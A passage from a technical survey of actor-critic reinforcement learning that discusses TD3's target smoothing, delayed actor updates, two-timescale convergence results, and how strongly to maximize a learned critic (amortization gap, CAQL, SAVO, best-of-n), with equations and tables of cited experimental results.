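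TD3's actor would still find the peak, since it maximizes the unsmoothed critic, but the critic would undervalue actions in earlier states that lead to it. Smoothing lowers the value of even a broad hill. In the looping problem with no bump, the best actor earns 100, but the smoothed target for entering the loop is about 95 instead of 99. An agent that could end the episode for a reward of 97 would do so, and earn 2 less than it would by entering the loop.

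The loss can be larger when actions have many dimensions, because the algorithm adds noise to each one. On a hill of the same curvature in 17 dimensions, noise of 0.2 lowers the average value by 0.68 per step instead of 0.04. A fixed noise level is more likely to lower performance on precise tasks, such as grasping a small object, than on tasks where nearby actions work about equally well.

### Target smoothing in recent algorithms

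Several recent algorithms for continuous control still use target smoothing. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) introduced MR.Q in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and tested it on 118 environments with the same settings. MR.Q keeps TD3's target noise of 0.2 but clips it at 0.3, which affects about 13 per cent of draws. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) and *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the same values in their algorithms. The second paper's algorithm builds on MR.Q and sets the exploration noise to zero while leaving the target noise at 0.2, so the two kinds of noise can be chosen separately.

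These algorithms are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent choices would be. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, scaled up TD3 to train humanoid robots in simulation and transferred one of the resulting policies to a real robot. They tested eight design choices, including batch size, exploration noise and using the lower of two estimates. They built directly on TD3 but did not report a test of target smoothing.

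SAC and its descendants don't need separate target noise, because they draw the next action from the actor's own distribution. Their targets therefore average over nearby actions, and the actor learns how wide that average should be. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) develops FastSAC, a version of SAC for humanoid robots, alongside FastTD3, and prefers FastSAC's learned exploration to a fixed noise schedule when training conditions vary widely. Current methods still commonly average over the next action, but TD3's descendants may do so as much because they inherited the settings as because new evidence shows that it helps.

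## Updating the actor more slowly than the critic

Each actor update relies on the critic's current estimates, so errors in the critic can make the update worse. If new data are correcting those errors, the actor can avoid some bad updates by waiting. TD3 therefore delays its actor updates, which is one of its three changes to DDPG.

### Giving the critic time to correct itself

Suppose the actor in the one-state problem is at 0.7, the agent explores around it, and each critic update removes a tenth of the remaining bump. The critic's slope at 0.7 starts at +4.0, although the true slope is −1.4. It falls to +3.5 after one critic update and +3.0 after two, and turns negative after 13. An actor that waits that long starts off in the right direction, while one that moves sooner climbs the bump and comes down only when the bump is too small to keep it there. In a longer task, the inflated value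 may by then have entered the targets for earlier states.

The target-network experiment led Fujimoto and colleagues to update the actor less often than the critic. They add that when the actor is updated very often, its updates repeat, because the critic has barely changed since the last step and still has the same errors.

TD3 sets $d$, the number of critic updates per actor update, to 2, so the actor gets about 500,000 updates in a million time steps. Fujimoto and colleagues expected a larger $d$ to reduce accumulated error further. But they trained the critics only once per time step, to keep the comparison with other algorithms fair, and warned that too few actor updates "would cripple learning". At $d = 100$, the actor would get only 10,000 updates. Training the critic more often per time step would avoid this shortage, but Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues found that many updates on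 the same data can make the critic diverge.

In TD3's ablation, removing the delay lowered the return on two of four tasks. The delay also slows the target networks. At $\tau = 0.005$, they need about 280 critic updates to move halfway to a fixed network, compared with about 140 without the delay. Some of the benefit may therefore come from slower targets rather than from a slower actor.

### Other ways to slow the actor

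A smaller learning rate for the actor has much the same effect as a delay. Suppose each critic update closes a fraction $c$ of the gap between the critic's estimates and the current actor's true values, and each actor update shifts those true values by $m$. With $d$ critic updates per actor update, the gap just before each actor update settles at

$$m\,\frac{(1-c)^d}{1-(1-c)^d}.$$

The table gives this gap for $c = 0.01$.

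| Critic updates per actor update | Gap, in multiples of $m$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 2 | 49 |
| 10 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 |

Halving the actor's learning rate halves $m$, which at $d = 1$ reduces the gap by about as much as a delay of two. The actor moves about the same distance per critic update either way, but the delay also saves computation. The smaller learning rate shortens each step, so the actor can more easily settle on a narrow false peak.

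This comparison assumes that half the change in the actor's weights produces half the change in value. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, argue that this often fails in continuous control. They estimate that a change in the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ can alter performance by an amount of order

$$\|\theta'-\theta\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\log\gamma}{\lambda},$$

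where $\lambda$ is the rate at which small differences between two trajectories grow. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and differences grow by 2 per cent per step, $\alpha$ is about 0.5. Making the actor's step 100 times smaller might then reduce the change in value by a factor of only 10. The critic could still fall behind an actor with a tiny learning rate.

DDPG and TD3 both use a slow target actor, which makes the critic's targets change more slowly. This weakens the feedback loop between the actor and the critic. However, the actor that chooses actions still follows the latest critic at full speed, so it can still move toward actions whose values the critic overestimates.

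Some algorithms instead limit how far the policy can change. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) divides the new probability of each recorded action by the old one. Once this ratio has moved too far in the direction the update favours, typically below 0.8 or above 1.2, clipping removes the gradient that would push it further. Wang and colleagues point out that this blocks excessive updates while the critic catches up, but doesn't pull back a ratio that has already gone too far. On Hopper, standard PPO made ten passes over each batch and regularly exceeded the limit. A version that made one pass stayed within the limit but performed worse.

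### Two-timescale convergence

Fujimoto and colleagues describe TD3 as a two-timescale algorithm, citing a convergence analysis by Konda and Tsitsiklis. In that analysis, the critic's step size $\alpha_k$ and the actor's step size $\beta_k$ both shrink as the number of updates $k$ grows, and satisfy

$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \sum_k \beta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k^2 < \infty, \quad \sum_k \beta_k^2 < \infty, \qquad \frac{\beta_k}{\alpha_k} \to 0.$$

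Because the sums of the step sizes diverge, both networks' weights can move as far as necessary, however poor their starting values. The sums of squares converge, which keeps the accumulated effect of random noise finite. The last condition separates the timescales. *Accelerated Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the slower component, the actor, has the step size that goes to zero faster.

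The choice $\alpha_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k = k^{-1}$ meets all these conditions. After a million updates, the critic's step size is about 0.00025, so it needs roughly 4,000 updates to close most of a gap. Over those updates, the actor's step sizes add up to about 0.004. The actor is therefore almost fixed while the critic converges, which keeps the critic almost converged as the actor changes. Both approximations improve as training goes on because $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ keeps falling.

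This separation lets theorists study the actor on its own. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), which models learning by several interacting agents, assumes an actor learning rate $\alpha_X$ far below the critic's. The distribution of states settles first, and then the critic. The paper can therefore replace the critic by its converged values $\bar Q$, and the actor's preference $\theta(o,a)$ for action $a$ after observation $o$ changes at the rate

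$$\dot\theta(o,a) = \alpha_X\big(\bar Q(o,a) - \bar V(o)\big),$$

where $\bar V(o)$ is the average of $\bar Q$ over the actor's choices. Actions that are better than average become more likely.

Konda and Tsitsiklis also need several assumptions about the problem and the networks:

- The actor is stochastic, and its action probabilities change smoothly with its weights.
- The data come from the current actor, and under every policy the state distribution settles quickly enough.
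- The critic is linear in a set of features that do not become redundant as the actor changes.
- These features can represent the derivatives of the actor's log-probabilities with respect to its weights, which is the stochastic counterpart of Silver and colleagues' compatibility condition.

Under these assumptions, and with a suitable form of temporal-difference learning, the gradient of performance comes arbitrarily close to zero. The actor may still end up at a local optimum.

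TD3 meets almost none of these conditions. Its critics are deep networks, its actor is deterministic, and its data come from a buffer filled by earlier actors. Its learning rates are constant, so the sums of their squares diverge. Most importantly, a delay of two keeps the ratio of actor speed to critic speed constant throughout training, whereas the theory requires that ratio to fall to zero. The table above illustrates this limitation, since the gap halves at $d = 2$ but more training at the same settings never reduces it further.

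Slowing the actor's updates, or even stopping them, would not correct a critic that lacks data. In the looping problem, the critic's estimate settled far too high even though the actor was fixed. Konda and Tsitsiklis exclude this case because their critic learns from the current actor's own experience, and the critic's features cover the directions that matter for the actor's update.

### Convergence with a fixed ratio

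Proofs of eventual convergence don't show how many samples an algorithm needs. *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) presented the first analysis of that number for actors and critics that update together at different rates. Later work has dropped the separation between timescales. In a single-timescale method, the actor's and critic's step sizes shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays fixed, as it does in TD3.

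Such a method can converge because the critic's lag depends on how fast the actor is moving. Near an optimum the true gradient is small, so the actor slows down and the critic catches up. The hard part is proving that the critic's errors don't keep the actor moving. Castro and Meir gave the first convergence proof in 2009, but they proved convergence only to a neighbourhood of an optimal value.

*Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026) compares how many samples different analyses require to learn a policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The last column leaves out constants, which can be very large.

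| Analysis | Both step sizes shrink like | Samples needed | At $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several analyses from 2021 onwards | $k^{-1/2}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 100,000,000 |
| A refinement from 2025 | $k^{-2/3}$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000,000 |
| Kumar, Dahan and colleagues | $k^{-1/2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 |

Earlier work showed that no algorithm can do better than $\epsilon^{-2}$ in general. The new result reaches this limit by reducing noise in the critic's updates, without changing the actor's update.

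1. The agent samples a state and action under the current actor, and the actor raises or lowers its preference for that action according to the critic's estimate of its advantage over the average.
2. The sample goes into a buffer that holds a fixed fraction of all samples so far, always the most recent ones.
3. The algorithm draws one transition from the buffer and computes its temporal-difference error twice, once with the current actor and critic and once with the previous ones.
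4. It combines both errors with a running average of past critic updates, and moves the critic along the result.

The running average is a form of momentum called STORM (stochastic recursive momentum). Ordinary momentum reduces noise but relies on outdated updates. The second error in step 3 corrects for this by measuring how much the update for the same transition has changed since the previous round. STORM alone was not enough for the proof, because the distribution of samples also shifts as the actor changes, so Kumar, Dahan and colleagues added the buffer.

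The theorem covers finite problems in which the actor and critic are tables with one entry per state-action pair. Every state must have some chance of being the starting state. The buffer must grow with training, although the paper says a fixed-size buffer should work in practice. The proof also assumes that, for every policy, the critic's average update moves it towards the true values at or above some minimum rate.

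Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026) object to assumptions of this last kind in *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*. The critic can only learn about actions that the actor keeps trying, but the best policy in an ordinary task usually settles on a single action in each state. They avoid this conflict by rewarding the actor for randomness and keeping every action's probability above a minimum. Their method then needs on the order of $1/\epsilon$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the $\epsilon^{-2}$ limit because $\epsilon$ here measures the distance from the best value of a different objective, which includes the reward for randomness.

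These results show that an actor-critic method can converge without an ever-growing separation between the actor's and critic's update rates. They don't cover false maxima, because a tabular critic doesn't generalize between actions.

### How many critic updates are enough?

Labbi and colleagues also analyse a schedule closer to TD3's, with $H$ critic updates between actor updates. They bound the critic's mean squared error by the sum of three terms. The first is the initial critic's error, which shrinks geometrically. The second is drift, which arises because each actor update changes the values the critic has to learn, and is proportional to the square of the actor's step size. The third is sampling noise, which is proportional to the critic's step size.

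A critic that lags behind the actor is biased. Each critic update shrinks this bias by a constant factor, so the required $H$ grows only like $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Beyond that point, extra updates mainly speed up early training. More updates can't remove the noise, because each one uses a new random sample.

The theorem's constants are too large for it to be useful in choosing $H$. For a test problem with four states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a weight of 0.05 on randomness, the formula for the minimum action probability gives about $e^{-13{,}000{,}000}$. The required $H$ grows at least as fast as the inverse of this probability.

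Much smaller values of $H$ worked in the experiments. Labbi and colleagues tested $H = 8$, 16, 32 and 64 on four grid worlds, from 2 by 2 to 4 by 4 cells, and four random problems with 4 to 16 states. They tuned the learning rates and ran 50 random seeds for 5,000 actor updates each. Performance rose with every increase in $H$, toward that of an actor with an exact critic.

However, they plotted performance against actor updates, and each run used 320,000 critic samples at $H = 64$ but only 40,000 at $H = 8$. With 40,000 samples, a run at $H = 64$ would have completed only 625 actor updates. The experiment therefore shows that each actor update is more useful when the critic is better trained, but not that updating the actor less often makes the best use of limited data.

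### Letting the actor move faster

Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin reversed the usual timescales in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022), updating the actor faster than the critic. They call this method critic-actor and prove that the tabular version converges.

Actor-critic with a fast critic approximates policy iteration, which fully computes the values of the current policy, then improves the policy, and repeats both steps. Critic-actor, in which the actor updates faster, resembles value iteration, which updates the values a little at a time, always assuming the best action under the current estimates. The fast actor approximates that best action. In the paper's experiments with tables and with linear and nonlinear function approximation, critic-actor performed about as well as actor-critic for a similar amount of computation.

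The case for delaying the actor therefore depends on the critic having errors that new data will correct, not on convergence alone. In the one-state problem, a fast actor at 0.7 would reach the top of the bump before the critic had changed much.

### The term missing from the actor's update

Waiting is one way to protect the actor from a critic that hasn't caught up. Another is to correct the actor's update for the critic's remaining error. Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, derive the exact difference between the true policy gradient and the usual actor update for a stochastic policy:

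$$\nabla_\theta J - \hat\nabla_\theta J = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_\theta}\big(\delta(s,a)\big).$$

Here $d_\theta$ is the discounted distribution of states and actions that the actor visits, $J$ is scaled by $1-\gamma$, and $\delta$ is the critic's temporal-difference error. The derivative on the right applies only to $d_\theta$, with $\delta$ held fixed. The usual update omits this derivative, which measures whether a change in the actor would lead to more states and actions that the critic underrates or more that it overrates.

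In the one-state problem, $\delta$ is the reward minus the critic's estimate, which is the negative of the bump. For a nearly deterministic actor at 0.7, the missing term is −5.4. Adding it to the critic's slope of +4.0 gives the true slope, −1.4.

Wen and colleagues estimate the missing term by training a second critic with $\delta$ as its reward. The actor then follows the sum of the two critics. This reverses the effect that Brandfonbrener and colleagues described, in which the critic's error acts as an extra reward for the actor. On a small grid world, the sum was closer to the true return than the first critic alone throughout training. The corrected method also reached its final return more than 150,000 environment steps sooner than the usual update.

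Adding the second critic to SAC improved sample efficiency on all three continuous control tasks, with five runs each. Wen and colleagues had to clip $\delta$ because large values could make the second critic unstable. Like delayed actor updates, the method can't correct an overestimate at actions the agent has never tried, because it can measure $\delta$ only where it has data.

### Anticipating the critic's response

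The same correction follows from treating the actor and critic as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. If the actor leads, it should choose its step by taking into account how the critic will adapt. Let $J_\pi$ be the actor's objective and $q$ the critic's values. Let $B$ hold the second derivatives of the critic's loss with respect to $q$, and let $C$ hold its mixed derivatives, with one row for each actor weight and one column for each entry of $q$. The leader then follows

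$$\nabla_\theta J_\pi - C B^{-1}\,\nabla_q J_\pi.$$

The first term is the gain if the critic stays fixed, and the second accounts for the critic's response. Wen and colleagues prove that the whole expression equals the true policy gradient if the critic is a table, if its loss weights states and actions by how often the current actor visits them, and if every starting state and action has nonzero probability.

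Suppose a task ends after one action. Action A gives a reward of 1, which the critic estimates correctly, while action B gives a reward of 0, which the critic estimates as 2. Moving 0.01 of probability from A to B raises the critic's estimate of expected reward by 0.01. The second term contributes −0.02, so the total is −0.01, which is the true change in expected reward.

The correction is hard to estimate from samples because a recorded batch doesn't show how its mix of states and actions would change with the actor. The practical version therefore treats that mix as fixed, which removes the correction entirely in the two-action example. In longer tasks, the equations imply that the rest of the correction only extends the update from starting states to later ones, which the usual actor update already includes.

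This probably explains why the Stackelberg version of SAC did no better than ordinary SAC in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. They attribute the result to the neural critic, for which the theorem doesn't hold. However, *Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (2021) reports that its Stackelberg algorithms always outperformed the ordinary versions when the actor was the leader. The theoretical link to the policy gradient is clear, but the evidence for a practical benefit is mixed.

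### Experiments with deep networks

TD3's published results compare only $d = 1$ and $d = 2$. Wen and colleagues tested a larger ratio with SAC on the pendulum task, a simulated reaching arm and HalfCheetah, and found that ten critic updates per actor update consistently did better than one. This change gave the critic extra training, so the result doesn't show whether updating the actor less often would help if the critic's training stayed the same.

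Wang and colleagues studied the same question in algorithms whose critic scores states instead of actions. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, updates the actor once per batch, limits how much that update can change the policy, and trains the critic separately. The four software libraries they list default to 5, 10, 20 and 80 critic updates per batch. Basic policy-gradient code usually trains both networks in one loop, so the critic gets no more updates than the actor.

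When Wang and colleagues increased only the number of critic updates, the basic method matched or beat PPO on all the standard continuous control tasks they tested and was less sensitive to its settings. They conclude that accurate value estimates matter more than limits on policy change.

The result of a second test is less clear. PPO failed on Hopper when each update used the whole batch instead of a small part of it, and its value estimates had large errors. But PPO trains the actor and critic in the same loop, so this change also reduced the number of actor updates. The failure could come from a badly trained critic, too few actor updates, or both.

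In these algorithms the actor learns from the returns of actions it has taken, and the critic mainly provides a baseline that reduces noise. The actor never follows the critic's action-gradient, so it can't climb a false peak between actions as it can in TD3. The results are good evidence that undertrained critics hold actors back, but a test of whether delay reduces critic exploitation would have to vary $d$ in an algorithm like TD3, keep the critic's training and the target networks' speed the same, and compare the estimated gain from each actor update with the true gain.

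## How thoroughly the critic is maximized

Delaying the actor changes how often it follows the critic. Algorithms also differ in how hard they search for the critic's best action, and a better search can hurt. On the bumpy critic, an actor that starts at 0 stays there and earns 1, while a perfect maximizer goes to the false peak and earns 0.37. But on the rippled critic, the perfect maximizer does far better than an actor stuck at 0.505.

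### The amortization gap

Training an actor to output high-valued actions, as DDPG, TD3 and SAC do, is called amortized maximization. Direct maximization instead searches for the critic's best action afresh at each state. The actor is faster, but one set of weights has to serve every state, and its output may fall short of the best action in any of them. Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, call this shortfall the amortization gap. For a deterministic actor it is

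$$G(s) = \max_a Q_w(s,a) - Q_w(s,\mu(s)).$$

For SAC, the gap is the difference between the actor's objective, including the entropy bonus, and the best value any distribution of the same form could achieve.

The gap is measured with the critic's values, so closing it raises the estimate but may not raise the return. The true value changes by the gap minus the increase in the critic's error. For the actor at 0 on the bumpy critic, the gap is 0.363 and the error increases by 0.997, so closing the gap lowers the true value by 0.634.

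If the critic's error never exceeds $\epsilon$ in magnitude for any action, a perfect maximizer picks an action worth at most $2\epsilon$ less than the best one. This bound is 0.02 for the rippled critic but 2 for the bumpy one, which is too large to be useful. The bound doesn't apply to a local climber, which can stop on the lower of two real hills even when the critic is perfect. However, only the errors along its path can mislead a local climber.

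Marino and colleagues measure the gap by starting from the actor's output in 100 states and taking 100 steps of gradient ascent on the critic. This method would give a gap of zero for the actor at 0, because gradient ascent from there can't reach a separate peak. They chose it because critics are usually most accurate near the current policy, so searching the whole action range might mostly measure the critic's errors.

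### From one actor to the exact maximum

The simplest way to improve on an actor's output is to refine it with a few gradient steps. Marino and colleagues train a network to do the refining. It receives the state, the current mean and spread of the action distribution (together $\lambda$), and the gradient of the objective with respect to them. It outputs a proposal $\delta$ and a gate $\omega$ between 0 and 1, and the new values are

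$$\lambda \leftarrow \omega\lambda + (1-\omega)\,\delta.$$

If the gate is 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the proposal is 0, the mean moves to 0.4. The network repeats this update five times at each decision. A standard gradient optimizer needed more than ten times as many iterations to reach a comparable objective.

Another option is to train several actors and use whichever output the critic scores highest. This raises the chance that one of them reaches the critic's highest peak, whether real or false. The bump's basin covers 17 per cent of the action range, so a single actor with a random start has a 17 per cent chance of ending on the bump. The chance that at least one actor ends there is 43 per cent with three actors and 84 per cent with ten. If any actor does, its output is used, because the critic scores the false peak above the best action.

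The cross-entropy method needs no gradient. It draws a batch of actions from a normal distribution, keeps those with the highest scores, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. QT-Opt, a system for robotic grasping, chooses its actions this way, drawing 64 samples and keeping the best 6. The bumpy critic's estimate exceeds 1 only on the bump, in about 5 per cent of the action range. If the first 64 samples were spread evenly, about three would land there and get the highest scores.

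Some methods use search to help a trained policy. Actor-Expert finds high-valued actions by gradient ascent on the critic and trains a stochastic policy to make those actions likely. Cross-entropy guided policies combine cross-entropy search with gradient descent.

Ryu, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *CAQL*, go furthest and compute the critic's maximum exactly. Their method works for critics built from ReLU units. Let $y$ be a unit's weighted input, which lies between known limits $M^-<0$ and $M^+>0$, and let $z$ be its output. A variable $\zeta$ that is either 0 or 1 records whether the unit is active:

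$$z \ge y,\quad z \ge 0,\quad z \le y - M^-(1-\zeta),\quad z \le M^+\zeta.$$

Setting $\zeta = 0$ forces $z = 0$, and setting $\zeta = 1$ forces $z = y$. Once every $\zeta$ is fixed, the critic is linear in the action and its maximum is easy to find. The critic has 48 hidden units, so there are up to $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) combinations of $\zeta$ values. A mixed-integer solver avoids trying them all by proving that whole groups of combinations can't contain the maximum. In the experiments, the solver stopped after 60 seconds or once it was within a small tolerance of the best value.

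The table gives the median time, in milliseconds, that each method took to maximize this small critic.

| Task | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy method | Exact maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.09 | 0.38 | 84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.30 | 263 |
| Humanoid | 0.14 | 0.64 | 71 |

Finding the critic's exact maximum takes little compute if the critic has a suitable functional form. The normalized advantage function (NAF) makes the critic quadratic in the action, so a formula gives its single peak. This rules out a second, false peak but also prevents the critic from representing two separate good actions. In experiments by Ryu and colleagues, NAF did clearly worse than their method on most tasks.

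### A stronger optimizer inside SAC

Marino and colleagues replaced SAC's actor with their iterative optimizer. With SAC's usual targets, the critic overestimated values more than it did with the ordinary actor, and the policy changed faster. They measured the overestimation by comparing the critic's estimates with returns from the environment on 100 state-action pairs from a random policy. The optimizer hadn't chosen these actions, so the extra error probably reached them through bootstrapped targets.

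They corrected this by making the targets more pessimistic. For two critics with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_Q$, the value in the target is $m - \beta\sigma_Q$. At $\beta = 1$, this is the lower of the two estimates, as in TD3. If the critics give 10 and 12, the value is 10 at $\beta = 1$ and 8.5 at $\beta = 2.5$. Raising $\beta$ to 2.5 reduced the overestimation and made training more stable. On Hopper, 2.5 was too pessimistic, so they used 1.5.

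With these penalties, the iterative optimizer matched or beat SAC on every task, with five runs each. The ordinary actor did not benefit from a larger $\beta$, so the need for it seems to come from the stronger optimizer. The two methods used different critic architectures on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

Better maximization may not explain most of the gain. The iterative optimizer can reach different peaks on different runs, which also makes the agent explore more widely. When Marino and colleagues gave the ordinary actor a more flexible distribution with several peaks, it matched the iterative optimizer's performance on Hopper and Walker2d but not on HalfCheetah.

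Extra maximization after training did not improve returns. Adding 50 gradient steps to the ordinary actor's choices made no noticeable difference to its return. Increasing the iterative optimizer's steps from five to ten improved its objective, but returns stayed about the same or fell slightly. This second result is consistent with critic exploitation, although entropy may explain part of the improvement in the objective.

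Using more iterations during training, by contrast, generally improved returns. Marino and colleagues explain that an agent in training tries the actions its optimizer finds and learns from the results. If the critic overrated those actions, the new data can correct it. At evaluation, the critic no longer learns, so its errors remain.

### Exact maximization and the range of actions

CAQL is a form of Q-learning for continuous actions that can use any of the three maximizers in the timing table. Ryu and colleagues compared the maximizers on Pendulum and five MuJoCo tasks, with episodes of 200 steps instead of the usual 1,000. They also narrowed the allowed action range, partly to imitate safety limits and partly because the exact solver is faster on a narrow range. The table gives average returns over 320 runs, from 32 combinations of settings with ten random seeds each.

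| Task | Action range | Exact | Gradient ascent | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ±0.25 | 293 | 211 | 197 |
| Hopper | ±1 | 352 | 252 | 242 |
| HalfCheetah | ±0.25 | 341 | 234 | 240 |
| HalfCheetah | ±0.5 | 395 | 436 | 378 |
| Ant | ±0.1 | 319 | 328 | 296 |
| Ant | ±0.25 | 362 | 389 | 393 |
| Humanoid | ±0.1 | 327 | 235 | 228 |
| Humanoid | ±0.25 | 267 | 364 | 309 |

On Hopper, which has only three action dimensions, exact maximization outperformed gradient ascent at every action range. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, it did better at the narrow range and worse at the wider one. Ryu and colleagues suspect that their small critic can't represent the value function of the harder tasks, and that finding its true maximum therefore impedes learning. A narrow range would reduce this problem by leaving fewer actions at which the critic can be badly wrong. But the range also changes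 the task, so the pattern is only suggestive.

The evidence that exact maximization made CAQL less sensitive to its settings is stronger than the evidence that it raised the best achievable return. With each method's best settings, CAQL's lead on Hopper with the full action range shrank to 460 against 428, well within the variation between runs. On Humanoid, its lead disappeared with an action range of ±0.1, and it still trailed gradient ascent at ±0.25, by 460 to 623.

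Ryu and colleagues also tried matching the precision of the search to the quality of the critic. Their method, dynamic tolerance, stops the optimizer early while the critic's temporal-difference errors are large and searches more precisely later. On HalfCheetah, gradient ascent achieved a return of 838 with a fixed 200 steps, 729 with a single step, and 897 with dynamic tolerance, which averaged 91 steps. Dynamic tolerance at its best setting beat the full search on all six tasks, though they tried three settings and the differences were often small compared with the spread. Maximizing an inaccurate critic precisely seems to have little benefit.

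In another test, they saved time by replacing the maximum with a quickly computed upper bound. This made the targets even higher, because the bound can exceed the critic's estimate for every available action. When they used the bound for every target, the return fell from 849 to 407 on HalfCheetah and from 703 to 333 on Humanoid. The bound is also looser in some states than in others, so higher targets may not be the only cause of the lower returns.

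### Several actors and simplified critics

The restricted walking tasks of Jain and colleagues, described earlier, have several real peaks in the value function, so a local climber is at a disadvantage even with an accurate critic. Their method, SAVO (successive actors for value optimization), adds actors that search for higher peaks. Once the first actor has proposed an action $a_0$, the next one climbs a surrogate critic:

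$$\Psi(s,a) = \max\{Q_w(s,a),\, Q_w(s,a_0)\}.$$

The surrogate is flat wherever the critic's estimate is below that of $a_0$, so it has no lower peaks where an actor could get stuck. Later surrogates raise the flat level to the best estimate found so far. Flat regions give an actor no gradient to follow, so SAVO trains networks to approximate the surrogates smoothly. The agent takes the proposed action that the critic scores highest.

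On the bumpy critic, this procedure would lead the second actor to the error. If the first actor is at 0, the surrogate is flat at 1 except between about 0.75 and 0.84, where the false peak rises above 1, so the second actor would have no other slope to climb.

Jain and colleagues prove that choosing among several proposals can't make the policy worse, but the proof assumes the critic's values are correct. With a learned critic, this choice guarantees only that the critic's estimate won't fall.

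In the SAVO experiments, the actions at the critic's higher peaks were evidently often better in the environment too. Over seven tasks with ten seeds each, SAVO did better overall than a single TD3 actor, an ensemble of actors, sampling around one actor, and cross-entropy search. Removing the extra actors from an agent trained with three, while keeping its critic, lowered the return substantially, so the extra actors had been finding better actions. On the ordinary versions of the walking tasks, where the value function has a simpler shape, all the methods performed well and extra actors brought little benefit.

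SAVO also uses the best proposal in the critic's targets, and it omits TD3's target smoothing. Jain and colleagues found that this omission was among the changes that mattered most, as one would expect where the critic's narrow peaks are real rather than errors. The extra actors slow inference. Across three configurations of increasing size, inference time rose from 0.062 to 0.122 seconds and return rose from 1,108 to 3,517.

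### Replacing the search with an actor

A recent experiment asks how much an agent loses by using an actor in place of a fresh search. Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, start from an algorithm that has no actor. In state $s$, it takes the action that maximizes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k} \beta_t\, \hat A_t(s,a) - \lambda_k\, D(\pi_0(s),a).$$

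Here $\hat A_t$ is the estimate, from round $t$ of training, of the advantage, which is the value of an action relative to the policy's own choice. The weights $\beta_t$ favour recent rounds, and $D$ penalizes distance from the initial policy $\pi_0$. Gao and colleagues compared an actor trained to output the solution with two methods that solve the problem at every decision. The table gives results for ten seeds on each of four MuJoCo tasks. Returns are on a common scale, and the margin is two standard errors.

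| Method | Return | Training time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Trained actor | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 10 minutes |
| Direct search without gradients | 1.03 ± 0.09 | 42 minutes |
| Direct search with gradients | 1.25 ± 0.09 | 83 minutes |

The actor's return lies between those of the two searches, and its difference from the better one is within the uncertainty. Amortization therefore sacrificed little return here and saved a lot of time. But neither search is guaranteed to find the highest peak when the objective has several, so the experiment doesn't test global maximization. The distance penalty also discourages large moves, and some errors may cancel when many rounds of estimates are summed.

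Their theory bounds the average shortfall from the optimal policy over $k$ rounds of training. When the summed advantage estimates are concave in the action, the terms for the actor's error shrink towards zero as $k$ grows, but the term for the critic's error remains. That term depends on the critic's error at the actor's own actions and at those of the optimal policy. A stronger search that found more overrated actions could therefore reduce the actor's error terms but increase the lasting term for the critic's error.

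An imprecise actor may still do harm. The theorem assumes a fixed limit on the actor's error in the weighted sum, but the weights grow. After 100 rounds they add up to 5,050, so meeting the same limit requires a much more precise solution relative to the average estimate.

### Maximizing in the target or when acting

A strong maximizer can choose the next action used in the critic's targets, the action the agent takes, or both. If it chooses only the agent's actions, the agent loses some reward when it takes an overrated action, but it also collects data that can correct the critic. If it chooses only the target actions, the overestimate spreads to earlier states, and the agent may never try the overrated action.

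CAQL is close to the second case. It uses the chosen maximizer for its targets, but in the experiments a trained actor, which Ryu and colleagues call an action function, chose the agent's actions. If $q^*$ is the maximum found in state $s$, this actor learns by reducing $(q^* - Q_w(s,\mu(s)))^2$. The resulting gradient step is

$$2\,\big(q^* - Q_w(s,\mu(s))\big)\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q_w(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)},$$

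which is DDPG's update multiplied by twice the remaining gap. The actor moves faster when the gap is large, but it still stops wherever the critic's slope is zero.

If this actor starts at 0 in the looping version of the one-state problem, it stays there and earns 100 in total, but the estimates settle at about 136 because the targets use the false peak. Without exploration, the agent would never try 0.796, so nothing would correct the estimates. CAQL's exploration noise starts large and shrinks slowly, so it would probably expose a false peak like this early in training. An error that appeared later could last much longer.

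The iterative optimizer and SAVO use strong maximization both to choose actions and to compute targets, so their agents try the same actions that raise the targets. This may be why both can benefit from strong maximization, although the iterative optimizer also needed extra pessimism. In all of these experiments the agent could collect new data, so they don't show how stronger maximization would perform with a fixed dataset.

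## Climbing the critic's gradient or choosing the best of n

Searching for actions that the critic scores highly can do more harm when the search optimizes harder or can reach actions that the data don't cover. Best-of-n selection draws $n$ candidate actions from a fixed source, usually an actor trained only to imitate recorded actions, and keeps the one with the highest critic score. A larger $n$ means stronger optimization, but the chosen action still comes from the source. Gradient ascent instead starts from an action and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the critic's score, so it can leave the source's range within a few steps.

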